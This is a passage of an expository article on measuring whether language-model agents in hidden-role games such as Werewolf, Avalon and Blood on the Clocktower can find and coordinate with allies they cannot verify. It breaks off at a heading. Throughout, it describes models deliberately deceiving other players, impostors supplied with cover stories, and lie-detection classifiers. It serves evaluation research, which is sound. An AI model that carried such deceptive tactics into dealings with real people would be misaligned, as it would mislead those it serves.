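# Measuring whether language-model agents can coordinate with unverifiable allies in hidden-role games

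## Hidden-role games and allies who cannot prove themselves

A hidden-role game, or social deduction game, secretly assigns players to two teams, and they must act on guesses about who is on which. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986. Many people now know it as Werewolf, after the theme Andrew Plotkin gave it in 1997. In most later games, as in Mafia, an informed minority, whose members usually know one another, plays against an uninformed majority, whose members know only their own roles. *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals*, which proposes a very simple five-player test game, calls the two sides "the Few" and "the Many". Here, *adversary* means a member of the minority and *good player* means a member of the majority, whatever terms a particular game uses.

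Researchers now have language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants, play these games. Much of the work concerns how well the adversaries deceive. Another question is whether players on the good side can find their allies and act with them when they cannot check one another's loyalty.

### One round of Mafia

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) studies how the wording of agents' speech affects play. In its seven-player Werewolf game, two werewolves play against a seer, a guard and three villagers.

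1. **Roles.** Before the first round, the program that runs the game tells each player their own role in secret. The werewolves also learn who their partner is. The other five learn nothing about anyone else.
2. **Night.** The werewolves choose one player to attack. The seer picks a player and learns which side that player is on. The guard protects one player, possibly themself, but never the same player on two nights running.
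3. **Talk.** In the morning everyone learns who died and what role the victim had. The living players then speak in public.
4. **Vote.** Each living player votes for someone or abstains, and the player with the most votes dies and shows their role. After a tie the tied players speak again and everyone votes again; after a second tie nobody dies.

The village wins when both werewolves are dead. The werewolves win as soon as they are at least as many as the living village players. Unless the guard blocks an attack, a single wrong execution on the first day loses the game for the village. It starts with five players and loses one on the first night, one to the execution and one on the second night, which leaves two village players against two werewolves.

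Davidoff's original rules have no seer or guard, so the good players have only talk, votes and deaths as evidence. Other games provide other sources of information, and how well even perfect play can do depends on which sources are available.

Players are never eliminated in Avalon. A leader proposes a team for a quest, all players vote on the proposal, and each member of an approved team hands in a success or fail card face down. One fail card is normally enough to make the quest fail, and it shows that at least one adversary was on the team, but not who. A successful quest doesn't prove that every member was good, because an adversary may hand in a success card to keep their cover. One good player, Merlin, knows some or all of the adversaries from the start but has to use this knowledge carefully, because one adversary, the Assassin, is trying to identify him.

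In Secret Hitler the evidence is noisier. An elected president draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to a chancellor, who enacts one. The deck starts with 6 liberal cards and 11 fascist ones, so about 24% of opening draws (165 of 680 combinations) contain no liberal card. In that case even two honest liberals must enact a fascist policy, and the other players have only their word for what they drew.

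Among Us adds a map, where the good players (crewmates) do tasks in various rooms while the adversaries (impostors) kill them. Crewmates sometimes witness a killing. In the commercial game, a few tasks also have a visible animation that impostors cannot produce, so a crewmate can prove their innocence to a bystander by doing one. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) removed this kind of proof from AmongUs-X, a text version of the game for language models, by making a faked task look the same as a real one to anyone in the room.

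Blood on the Clocktower gives each player a character with its own ability, and many players on the good team have information worth sharing. But the moderator may give false information to players who are "drunk" or "poisoned", so an honest ally can report something untrue. Players may talk in private, and they can keep talking after their characters die.

### The problem a good player faces

A player on the good team who has learned something can rarely use it alone, because an execution takes several votes. Suppose the seer has found a werewolf on the first night and one villager has died. Four other players are alive, and one of them is the second werewolf. If the seer speaks in public, both werewolves hear it and know whom to attack next. If the rules allow private messages, as Clocktower's do, the seer can seek the needed votes by confiding in some of the four. Each player told adds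 25 percentage points to the risk that the second werewolf is among them, so confiding in two carries a 50% risk.

The listener is no better off. A villager hears someone announce that they are the seer and that player 4 is a werewolf. The true seer can say this honestly, and either werewolf can say it as a lie. Let *p* be the probability that the true seer would make this announcement and *q* the probability that a given werewolf would. If nobody else ever makes such a claim, and the villager has no other evidence, then the probability that the speaker really is the seer is

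*p* / (*p* + 2*q*).

When *p* equals *q*, this probability is one in three. If a werewolf is only a tenth as likely as the seer to make the claim, it is 83%. The wording is identical in both cases, so the villager's belief should depend on how often each kind of player makes such claims. The villager has to estimate those rates while the werewolves have a strong incentive to distort the estimate.

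The good players have to share information with their allies while adversaries listen, and they have to judge reports without always being able to tell from the wording whether they are hearing a friend's truth or an enemy's lie. An *unverifiable ally* is a teammate whose membership and intentions a player cannot check directly.

Agents that know who their allies are don't have this difficulty. Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. All of them started with the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decisions. A finding could be wrong, but no agent had been secretly instructed to mislead the others.

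*Ad hoc teamwork* comes closer. The term covers cooperation between unfamiliar partners who share a goal but have had no chance to agree on how to pursue it. This is hard even when everyone is loyal. Mirakhor also studied agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. On one set of training data, agents from one existing method averaged 23.90 points when they played with copies of themselves and 3.10 when their partners came from separate training runs of the same method, because they had learned private conventions that strangers did not share. *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023) treats Avalon as a case of ad hoc teamwork, and the label partly fits the good players, who are strangers with a common aim. But unlike a Hanabi player, an Avalon player does not know whether a partner wants the same result. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) explains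 that villagers have to tell friend from foe before they can coordinate.

Several studies use hidden-role games to test lie detection, which is only part of telling friend from foe. *Among Us*, a paper named after the game, evaluates 18 models as deceivers and as detectors, and also tests classifiers that read a model's internal activations for signs of lying. A perfect lie detector would help a villager a great deal, but it would not be enough to identify allies and coordinate with them. An adversary can do harm without lying; for example, *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes werewolves who vote against their own partner to earn the village's trust. A poisoned Clocktower player says false things despite being loyal. And a villager who has correctly spotted a liar has only one vote, so they still need others to vote with them.

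### How a language model takes a seat

An *agent* here is a language model together with its instructions, its memory and the moves open to it. The model reads and writes text, so whatever a human player would see at the table has to be given to it in writing. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a text version of Among Us in which the agents put their movements, actions and suspicions into words, leaving a readable record of the whole game.

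Each agent's prompt contains the rules and its role. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), which uses Avalon, a good player's prompt contains a name, the role of loyal Servant of Arthur, the goal, and a warning that the adversaries know each other while the good players have no special knowledge. The adversary's prompt also has a private line naming the evil players. Both prompts include advice. The good player is told to approve a team only if it trusts everyone on it, and the prompt in *Cooperation on the Fly* has a similar tip about keeping suspects off the quest team. Anyone judging such an evaluation should read this advice first, because an agent that refuses every doubtful team may be following the tip rather than its own assessment of the other players.

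The agent gets an updated text at every turn. In AmongUs-X, this text contains the agent's identity, its past observations, the legal actions and, in meetings, the discussion so far. The agent writes its reasoning, which no other player sees, and then gives an action, a public statement or a vote in a fixed format. A meeting has three rounds of discussion, and then all players vote at the same time.

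Designs differ in how they turn reasoning into speech. The agents in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* first choose a structured move, such as an accusation. The same model then words it as a sentence, which an optional rewriter can replace. Because the move is chosen before it is worded, an experimenter can change an accusation's tone without changing the accusation itself. Votes and night actions skip the wording step. The Werewolf prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) require less prose. The agent returns a belief value, with a higher number meaning that a player is more likely good, and then a target for its speech with a reason, and a vote.

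Memory needs the most care. An agent can forget what happened over a long game, so builders have it keep notes or maintain a record for it. Mirakhor found agents that mentioned rooms they had never entered, and others that repeated a claim from the discussion as if they had seen the event themselves. AmongUs-X therefore stores first-hand observations separately from what other players have said. A speech validator also cut the crewmates' rate of hallucinated claims from 26.3% to 7.8%. An evaluator who doesn't fix such faults will find many players on the good side making false statements, and may mistake their memory errors for poor judgement of other players.

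Hidden-role games suit measurement well, mainly because the evaluator assigns the roles. Outside a game, there is seldom a record of who is loyal to whom. In these games, the program records every player's true side and hides it from the good players, so an evaluator can compare each suspicion, accusation and vote with the truth at the moment it occurs. Among Us also logs where everyone was, which lets the evaluator check alibis. The evaluator can also ask an agent in private, at fixed moments, how probable it is that each other player is an adversary. Mirakhor uses this method, called *belief elicitation*, before and after each discussion. The final result of the game is a much poorer guide than these measures. As Mirakhor points out, an impostor can win by hiding until time runs out without deceiving anyone, and a crewmate can eject an impostor on a vote without evidence.

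### Trust and coordination

*Trust* here means a player's belief that another player is on the same team, together with a willingness to act on that belief at some risk. The belief part is close to the definition in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), an early study of Werewolf, where an agent trusts others if it believes they are its teammates and shows this in its reflections or responses. Believing an accusation enough to vote on it counts as trust in that study, as does a seer's decision to say something that may expose its role in the hope that potential teammates will work with it. A bare "I agree" does not count because it has no substance. The seer example shows why the definition here includes risk, since agreement is weak evidence of trust when a player loses nothing by being wrong.

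Only village players can trust in this sense, because werewolves know who their partners are. When *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* collected scores from all players, werewolves always gave a teammate a 10, while village players' scores for a teammate ranged from 3 to 9. The village scores expressed confidence in a guess about identity, so the study treated only those as trust. Evaluators who collect a belief value from every role, as the prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies* do, should likewise exclude the werewolves' values before averaging.

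*Coordination* means that the good players act together toward their shared goal. In these games, they do this mainly by pooling information and voting for the same correct target. Coordination often accompanies trust, but either can occur without the other. An example is the first day of the seven-player game, when one villager is dead and four good players (A, B, C and D) and two werewolves (X and Y) are alive.

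Suppose first that discussion has led each of the four good players to believe, correctly, that the other three are on the village side and that X and Y are the werewolves, but they haven't agreed which of the two to execute first. A and B vote for X, C and D vote for Y, and the two werewolves vote for A. The result is a three-way tie, the second vote goes the same way, and nobody dies. The four failed to coordinate even though their trust in each other was complete and accurate. After the next night, three good players face two werewolves, and the village will lose unless it executes a werewolf at the following vote or the guard blocks an attack.

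Now suppose that none of the four has any idea which side the others are on. X claims to be the seer and reports the sides of two players, but the rules allow a seer only one check a night, and only one night has passed. D points this out and proposes a vote against X. A, B and C compare the claim with the rules, see that D is right, and vote with D. They would have done the same if Y had made the proposal. The four votes eliminate X, so the good players have coordinated without trusting anyone. An evaluator who measured trust by votes would misjudge both games.

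When trust or coordination breaks down among good players, the cause is often one of three failures. *Free-riding* is leaving allies to take on the work and risks of finding adversaries while sharing in the win. In a *mistaken accusation*, a good player accuses or votes against another good player. A *false signal* is a message or act that leads others to a wrong belief about roles or facts, whether through a lie, an error or a garbled transmission.

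## What exploratory studies have observed

Much of the early evidence on how these failures arise comes from people who had language models play a hidden-role game and then read the logs. One developer did this with Blood on the Clocktower and Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to see how well the players cooperated. Clocktower is useful for this because the same model plays both the good players, who have to guess who their allies are, and their adversaries, the evil players, who know theirs.

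### Claude in Blood on the Clocktower

Every player had four chances to act each day, and the program reshuffled the turn order each time. A player could send a message to any number of others, nominate someone for execution (which starts a vote), pass, or use the Slayer character's one-time shot. Each prompt contained the rules, the characters that might be in play, basic strategy advice, recent events and the player's own notes. At the end of each night, the players added the most important events to their notes, along with five pieces of advice to themselves on how to help their team win. The program then deleted the recent events, so only the notes carried over to the next day.

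The developer read a few dozen games played by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The good players' advice was mostly about their own play, and they cooperated little beyond planning to persuade others to vote for their nominations. In human games, the developer had seen good players become confident enough by the end to rely on a few selected allies, but the Claude players never reached that point.

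Good players have some reason to be cautious, because the evil team may kill or poison a powerful character who speaks up too early. The evil team doesn't have this reason, but the developer saw no evil team use either of two tactics that depend on sharing information. The Demon, who leads the team, learns the names of three good characters that are not in play and could pass them to the other members, the Minions, who could then safely pretend to be those characters. The Spy, a Minion who sees everyone's character, could tell the Demon whom to kill first.

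The developer then added advice for evil players to every prompt. It recommended that they coordinate by private message, that the Demon pass on the three names, and that the Minions tell their teammates which characters they were. The evil players now did these things, but the Spies still didn't share what they knew, even though they had written it in their notes. The advice had opened with a general recommendation to message teammates and make the best use of the team's information, which covers what a Spy knows, but the players followed only the specific examples.

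A single game log can show that a failure occurs, such as a Spy knowing every character and never telling the Demon, but estimating how often it happens takes more evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer read 36 games, 12 with each model, and that no evil team shared the three names in any of them. If teams shared them in 8% of games, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no case in 36. By the same standard, the true rate for a single model with 12 games could be as high as 22%. The actual sample also mixed different prompts, and the developer describes the observations as qualitative.

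### Why known allies cooperated so little

The evil team serves as a rough control group because its players knew who their allies were. They didn't cooperate well either, so distrust alone is unlikely to explain the good team's poor cooperation, though it may have made it worse.

The comparison is rough because the two teams have different jobs. Werewolf is one of the multi-agent tests in *MultiAgentBench*, where Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that werewolves can often win without much overt teamwork, whereas villagers depend on it. If the same is true of Clocktower, evil players may have cooperated little because they had less to gain from it. A better control would be to tell a good player truthfully who one of their allies is.

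AI companies have concentrated on training agents that work alone, and the developer speculates that Claude has therefore not learned to pursue goals together with other agents. This would explain why both teams cooperated poorly. But Haiku, the weakest player of the three models, was the only one whose evil players messaged each other without being told to, though their messages didn't help much. The developer suggests that reasoning training may have made the Claude 4 models more inclined to solve problems alone. No game tested this. Sonnet and Opus differ from Haiku in many respects, and both played with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts. Running one model with and without extended thinking would at least show whether long private reasoning reduces contact with allies.

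The design of the agents could also be responsible. A message to a teammate used up one of four daily actions, the nightly prompt asked each player for advice separately, and the program never asked allies to agree on a plan. In Foaster's undated Werewolf comparison of models from 2025, such as GPT-5, the two werewolves instead had a private chat every night in which they chose a victim. In one chat, they decided to spare a player who might be the Witch, because she could save herself and so prove her claim. They picked another victim, agreed who would say what the next day, and prepared an explanation in case nobody died.

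Language models can cooperate closely with a known ally, though Foaster found this kind of planning only in stronger models. In another chat, two werewolves spent eight messages proposing the same victim and asking each other to agree. Cooperation could also be too obvious. Two werewolves run by GPT-OSS-120B defended themselves with nearly the same argument, and a villager took this as proof that they were partners. Foaster used a different game and different models as well as a nightly chat, so we cannot tell from its results which of these made the difference. An evaluator could test the effect of the chat by giving Clocktower's evil players a nightly chat and changing nothing else.

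Short memory probably doesn't explain why the Spies stayed silent, since they had the information in their notes. It may matter more for good players, whose trust in an unverifiable ally often rests on many small observations over several days. A player who keeps only the most important events may lose those observations. Running the game with the full history in the prompt would test this.

Changes to the prompt can have large effects on play. The Clocktower developer found that renaming dead players "ghosts" cleared up a persistent confusion about whether they could talk. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, which describes a ranking of models on the same game, reports that performance improved significantly when the site's creator required every model to show that it had considered several possibilities for which player held which role. All the models improved, even those that already reasoned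 at length before answering. This result is about overall play and does not isolate cooperation. Still, an evaluator who sees poor cooperation under one set of prompts should try another set before attributing it to the model.

### Errors that allies share

Two of the Clocktower games show good players agreeing for bad reasons. In the first, Emily's power as the Virgin had already proved that she was good. Susan claimed to be the Investigator and said she had learned that Emily was the Poisoner, an evil character. This had to be false, but an honest Investigator could have been given false information if she was poisoned. Emily ruled out poisoning by inventing a rule that real Investigators get true information about Virgins even when poisoned. Three other good players repeated the rule as their reason for voting to execute Susan, and when the developer checked their private reasoning, none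 of them had questioned it. Susan turned out to be the Demon, and the good team won.

This game looks like a success if judged only by the result or the votes. The players also trusted the right person. The developer suspects that they accepted the rule because Emily had proved her loyalty and they did not expect her to say anything false. But a loyal ally can still misunderstand the rules. If Susan had been a poisoned Investigator, the same reasoning would have led four good players to execute an ally.

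In the second game, Emily was the Empath, who learns each night how many of her two living neighbours are evil. She announced that both were. Susan, who was one of those neighbours and again the Demon, argued that this was impossible with only two evil players in the game, unless one was a Spy. This was wrong, because the two evil players could be sitting one on each side of the Empath. Susan's private reasoning shows she knew Emily was right.

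None of the players believed Susan, but they didn't give that reason. John, a good player, replied that a Spy appears good to the Empath, and that Emily's number could result from poisoning, drunkenness or a Recluse, a good character who can appear evil. Four other good players gave versions of the same answer, as did Susan's own Minion, who wanted to distance herself from a partner in trouble.

The developer calls this groupthink and believes the other players adopted John's argument. But every seat ran a Claude model, and copies of one model may make the same mistake independently. If the others had read John's reply before they answered, an evaluator cannot tell from the logs which explanation is right. The evaluator could instead ask each player privately for a reason before anyone speaks, and again after the discussion. If most players give John's reason the first time, the error comes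 from the model they share. If they give it only the second time, they probably copied it. The developer proposes making players cite numbered sections of the rules, which might help in either case.

### Seers who speak and Seers who stay silent

Zhu and colleagues describe Werewolf cases about what a good player should tell supposed allies who may be enemies. In one, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, played the Seer. It repeatedly insisted that it was innocent, claimed to be the Seer and promised to share future findings, but gave no inspection results. The other players lost trust in it and voted it out on the first day. A werewolf could have made the same promises just as safely, so the village had little reason to believe them. Naming a particular player as a werewolf is riskier for a liar, because later evidence may contradict the accusation.

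A Seer run by GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, found a werewolf on the first night but did not tell the village. She was also unwilling to take the lead by running for sheriff, an office whose holder has one and a half votes. When the werewolves attacked her, the Witch, also run by GPT-4o, withheld the antidote that could have saved her, and the village lost.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this defeat to a lack of mutual trust, but the private reasoning they describe also fits other explanations. The Seer feared attracting the werewolves' attention, which is a reason to stay silent even if she thought most listeners were loyal. The Witch worried about wasting her antidote, and she may not have known whom she would be saving because the Seer had never revealed her role. Asking the agents what they believe just before each decision would help separate low trust from fear of taking a risk.

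As with the tips in the Avalon prompts, written advice can produce what looks like distrust. The Werewolf prompt in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* included advice to be careful not to reveal one's role casually.

In a third case, villagers run by Llama-3.3-70B told each other much more. The werewolves killed the Guard on the first night. The Witch then revealed his role and won the election for sheriff. On the second day the village voted out one werewolf, and the Seer revealed her role and her results, including that the Witch was not a werewolf. The werewolves killed the Witch the following night, but he passed the sheriff's badge to the Seer as he died. She exposed a second werewolf, whom the village voted out. When she died, the badge went to the last villager, who outvoted the last werewolf by one and a half votes to one.

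The three cases alone cannot show that disclosure wins games. Zhu and colleagues also ran many full games in which GPT-4o always played the werewolves. Villagers run by Llama-3.3-70B won 35% of them and GPT-4o villagers won 25%, while four other models each won less than 10%, so the third case was not the usual outcome even for the best model. To find out whether disclosure helped, someone would have to count how often Seers disclosed their results and compare games with and without disclosure.

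Foaster describes a game that a Seer lost after correctly announcing on the first day that the mayor was a werewolf. Two of her allies, both run by GPT-OSS-120B, replied that there was no concrete evidence yet, recommended caution, and then voted to eliminate her.

Another of Foaster's Seers used her knowledge without revealing her role. The villagers in this game ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Seer, Eve, was also mayor. She had learned from her night check that Nina was a werewolf. In public she instead cited the mayoral election, in which only Nina and one other player had voted for Nina. After each message, Foaster recorded how willing every good player was to eliminate Nina. Before the discussion, Eve's three allies stood between 45% and 60%. The biggest jump came when one of them, Bob, publicly committed to voting to eliminate Nina. His figure rose from 65% to 85%, and the other two rose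 by 10 and 12 points. By the end all three were at about 90%, and the village eliminated Nina. These measurements show how coordination formed during the discussion, which the final votes alone would not. However, they cover only one game, in which Eve's allies ran the same model as she did.

### From cases to counts

In 2023, *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* tried to chart trust between players. For different stages of a game, it drew a table with a row and a column for each of the seven players and marked a cell when one player's words showed trust in another. It published tables for two five-day games played by GPT-3.5-turbo. In one game, the agents could draw on lessons from 20 earlier games. Marks accumulated in both games as the days passed, though some disappeared when a player changed their mind. The game with lessons had more marks, especially mutual ones,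 and the study suggests that this may partly explain why lessons sometimes raised the village's win rate.

Two games are too few to support that explanation. The tables also don't separate deserved from misplaced trust, since a villager who trusts a werewolf gets the same mark as one who trusts the Seer. More marks could mean that villagers were coming to trust each other or that a werewolf was gaining their trust. A later evaluator can easily count deserved and misplaced trust separately by checking each mark against the players' true sides.

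Newer comparisons cover far more games but mostly measure who wins. In May 2026, Clocktower Radio listed 27 models and 1,560 games, of which the good team had won 60%. Each game has eight players, with one model playing the whole good team and another the whole evil team. The models then swap sides and play again with the same roles. The site uses all the results to calculate a Bradley-Terry rating for each model, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The list includes none of the three Claude models from the earlier study.

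| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1691 ± 62 | 81% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1397 ± 70 | 54% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1218 ± 93 | 13% | 37% |

The order at the top is uncertain because the leader's margin of error overlaps with those of the next ten models. The differences between the two win rates are more relevant here. Kimi K2.6 won nearly as often on the evil side as on the good side, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview won much more often on the good side. A single rating for both sides hides this difference, but the separate win rates don't adjust for the strength of each model's opponents.

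A high win rate for the good team could mean that its players identified their allies and voted together, that one of them solved the puzzle alone, or that the evil team gave itself away. Since all good players in a game run the same model, the results also don't show whether a model can work with allies that reason differently.

Foaster rates each model separately as villager and as werewolf. Its first round had seven models, with ten games per pair, and it has since profiled ten models. GPT-5 was strongest in both roles, with 1476 points as villager and 1508 as werewolf. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better as villager (1360) than as werewolf (1163). Results for individual pairings are less reliable because they appear to rest on about five games per side.

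Foaster also reports the share of games in which the villagers eliminate their own Seer or Witch, which it calls auto-sabotage, and the share in which they eliminate a werewolf on the first day. These measures reflect the good players' failures more directly than wins do, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often these events would happen by chance.

Foaster measures manipulation by werewolves as the share of days on which the village eliminates a good player. The game starts with six players, two of them werewolves. On the first day, three of the five surviving players are usually good, or four of six if the Witch has saved the victim, so a village that chose at random would eliminate a good player 60% to 67% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-day figure as werewolf was about 60%, which is no higher than chance and so is no evidence that its werewolves misled anyone. GPT-5's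 figure of about 93% is far above chance. Villages facing the other five models in the chart eliminated a good player in 14% to 53% of cases, so they did better than random.

By the same calculation, the chance rate for eliminating a werewolf on the first day is 33% to 40%. Villagers run by Kimi-K2 were below chance at 27.5%, while a later version of the model reached 45%, slightly above chance.

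## Choosing the game and fixing the conditions of play

Chance rates and most other results depend on the rules of the game. When Mirakhor had 21 models play AmongUs-X against copies of themselves, the crewmates' win rate ranged from 40% to 87% across models and from 46% to 94% across four combinations of group size and number of impostors. The set-up mattered about as much as the model, so an evaluator should fix the conditions of play before the first game and keep them the same for every model.

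### What evidence the game provides

Mafia in its original form suits a study of talk because the players have little else to go on. But with such thin evidence, an evaluator often can't tell whether a good player judged an ally reasonably. Among Us provides firmer evidence because the evaluator can check any alibi against the game log. However, crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so a win may not involve any trust.

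Avalon never eliminates anyone, so an evaluator can follow every player's judgements to the end. For small groups, theorists have also calculated how often a good team that played perfectly would win. Secret Hitler tests how much benefit of the doubt players give an ally, because honest liberals sometimes have to enact a fascist policy. It also allows a comparison with people, because Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, collected about 1,000 games, including the chat, from a website where experienced players compete. Clocktower suits a study of loyal allies who report false information, but it has so many characters and exceptions that an evaluator can mistake a misread rule for distrust.

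*MINDGAMES* (2026), a benchmark of four games, treats different games as tests of different social abilities, so a result from one game may not hold in another. If the budget allows a second game, a purely cooperative one such as Hanabi is useful to add. If agents cannot pool information even when nobody is an enemy, distrust doesn't explain the problem.

### How many adversaries

Two adversaries suit a study of trust better than one because they can vouch for each other, or one can accuse the other to gain credit with the good players. A single adversary has no partner to vouch for, and one correct vote ends the game.

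The number of impostors also has a large effect on who wins. In two AmongUs-X configurations with six players and the same time limit, crewmates won 92% of games against one impostor and 46% against two, with 480 games in each configuration. Mirakhor attributes the drop to impostors covering for each other, but the win condition may explain much of it. Impostors win once they are at least as many as the crewmates, so a lone impostor among five crewmates has to eliminate four of them, while two impostors among four crewmates have to eliminate only two.

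### Public or private talk

The available communication channels limit what even a perfect team could achieve. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) develops a mathematical theory of best play. The good players first fix a joint strategy, including how they will communicate. The adversaries know this strategy and respond as well as they can. The *value* of the game is the good team's expected result under these conditions, or its chance of winning if the only outcomes are a win and a loss. The order matters because, if the adversaries had to fix their strategy first, the good players could agree on a long random password and expose anyone who failed to say it.

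A coin-matching game shows the effect of the communication channel. One of *n* players is secretly the adversary. All players choose heads or tails simultaneously, and the good team wins only if all *n* choices match, including the adversary's. Without talk, the good players can do no better than choose at random, which wins with probability 1/2^(*n*−1), or 1 in 16 for five players. Public talk doesn't help, because if the good players agree aloud on heads, the adversary hears them and plays tails.

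With private channels, the value rises to 1/(*n*+1), or 1 in 6 for five players. The group uses a procedure that picks at random one of the 12 patterns of five coins in which at most one coin differs from the rest. Each player learns only their own coin. Suppose the adversary's coin is heads. Six patterns are then equally likely:

- In one, all five coins are heads, and the good team wins if the adversary plays heads.
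- In another, the other four coins are tails, and the good team wins if the adversary plays tails.
- In the remaining four, one of the good players has the odd coin, and the good team loses.

The good team wins in one of the six whatever the adversary does. In a group of three, the value is 1 in 4 with or without private channels, but in a group of seven, private channels raise it from 1 in 64 to 1 in 8. If everyone knew who the adversary was and the good players could talk in private, the good players would win half the time.

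Language models are unlikely to reach the private value by chatting. To reach it, the players need a cryptographic protocol that draws a pattern none of them sees in full, and Carminati and colleagues point out that such strategies would look nothing like natural language. The private value is therefore best treated as an upper bound on their performance. The distinction between public and private channels is also not strict. When players have limited computing power, they can use public-key encryption to hold private conversations in public, and agents that can run code might do this.

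Public talk gives every player the same evidence, which makes their judgements easier to compare. Private talk lets the evaluator see whom a player confides in, which is a direct sign of trust because confiding in the wrong player can hurt the one who confides. If the evaluator allows private messages, the rules must state whether other players can see that one player has messaged another. In the theory, they can see this but can't read the message. The rules should also state whether players speak in turn or all at once.

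### Special roles

Carminati and colleagues calculated exact values for several versions of Avalon with two adversaries. Mordred is an adversary whom Merlin cannot see. Percival is a good player who sees Merlin and an adversary called Morgana but does not know which is which.

| Special roles in play | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
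| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | not solved |

A good team that wins 45% of its five-player games without special roles has done better than perfect play can guarantee, so its opponents must have made mistakes or it was lucky. With Merlin, 45% is far below what the team could have achieved. In the last row, adding Percival and Morgana to the game with Merlin and Mordred raises the value by almost 15 percentage points, which shows how much partial verification can help.

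All these values assume private channels, so they are upper limits for a game with public talk only. Exact values for public talk are harder to compute. Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every such game.

The row with two Mordreds is a reason to write prompts carefully. Merlin knows nothing in this version, but the adversaries still win if they guess who Merlin is. The good team wins almost 28% of games, compared with 30% in the plain game. One would expect the guess to cut that rate by a third, to 20%, but one good player holds a different card from the others, and a perfect team can exploit this.

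An evaluator should give all ordinary good players exactly the same role text, without labels such as "Villager 1" and "Villager 2", because the good team can use even a small difference to work out who is good. In a simple three-player game, two good players and one adversary vote to elect one player, and the good team wins if that player is good. If the good players have identical cards, they can win at most two thirds of the time. If one of their cards has a small mark, they can always win by truthfully announcing which card they hold. If the adversary claims to hold either card, two players have made the same claim, and the third must be good. If the adversary makes no claim, both players who did are good.

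The main condition should exclude roles that let a player prove their loyalty in public, because they remove the uncertainty under study. But at least one good player should have private information, or the team will have little to pool. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a third faction, a Jester who wins by being voted out. A villager who recognises the Jester's suspicious behaviour should not vote for them, so a vote no longer follows directly from suspicion.

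### Memory and other aids

In AmongUs-X, agents without memory invented locations in 59.8% of their meeting statements. Agents that kept a free-form summary did no better, at 64.5%. The rate was 7.8% in the full system, where agents fill in a structured ledger of at most 80 words every turn, with slots for where they have been, whom they saw, their task, their suspicions and any crime they witnessed. Mirakhor attributes the lower rate to the ledger, but the full system also includes the speech validator, which lowered the crewmates' rate considerably, so the ledger alone does not account for the 7.8%.

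The form of the discussion matters too. AmongUs-X meetings have three stages, in which players report what they saw, question one another, and then say how they will vote. Without these stages, ejection accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.5%, according to Mirakhor's text. Mirakhor's chart instead shows the ejection success rate, which fell from 40.2% to 33.3%, and the skip rate, which rose from 37.3% to 47.3%.

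If both rates in the chart are shares of all meetings, then when crewmates ejected someone, that player was an impostor about 64% of the time with the stages and 63% without them. On that reading, the stages made crewmates more willing to eject someone but hardly better at identifying impostors. The accuracy figures in the text suggest a larger improvement in judgement, so anyone citing this result should say which measure they are using.

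Critics may object that an evaluation with so many aids measures the aids and not the model. Mirakhor's defence is that they are "benchmark controls", which neither train the model nor reveal anyone's role. This is a good defence of the ledger, which preserves only what the agent itself has seen and concluded. It is weaker for some of the other aids:

- The simulator checks claims about locations against its logs and marks them in the listeners' prompts as lies or as confirmed. This does part of the work of judging an ally. A study of unverifiable allies should leave it out, or flag only contradictions with what the listener saw.
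- The validator gives a speaker points for offering to prove their innocence with a visible task, even though a faked task in AmongUs-X looks the same as a real one.
- Impostors receive prepared cover stories. With the validator on, 54.6% of their statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% when it was off. Crewmates therefore face more capable liars than the model would be without help.

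A reasonable compromise is to run the main comparison with only the aids that preserve an agent's own observations, then repeat part of it without any aids. If the ranking of the models changes, the evaluator should report both results.

Other kinds of help may have no benefit. Bauer tested several on Llama 3.3 70B in five-player Secret Hitler, with scripted players in the other four seats. The model won 55.8% of games without help. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before each action, lowered its win rate by 11.1 points, while giving it a memory of its earlier thoughts raised it by 0.7. When the model played a liberal, the two together raised its win rate by 3.9 points, but each alone lowered it.

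These results show no consistent gain, but they don't rule one out. Bauer ran somewhat more than 100 games per setting, and with 100 games each, two identical agents can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. The results for liberals alone are more uncertain, because the model was a liberal in only about three out of five games.

Single words can matter as much as these larger aids. Stressing the rule about dead players in two places in the prompt did not end the confusion, so the Clocktower developer renamed them "ghosts". Under the old wording, a good player might have dismissed a dead ally's true report, which would have looked like distrust in the log. Role names can also mislead. Evil players kept targeting the Investigator as though that character were still gaining information, but the Investigator learns something only at the start. They didn't treat three other characters with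 the same limitation this way, and the developer suspects that "Investigator" sounds more threatening. A few pilot games with neutral names would reveal such effects.

### Who fills the other seats

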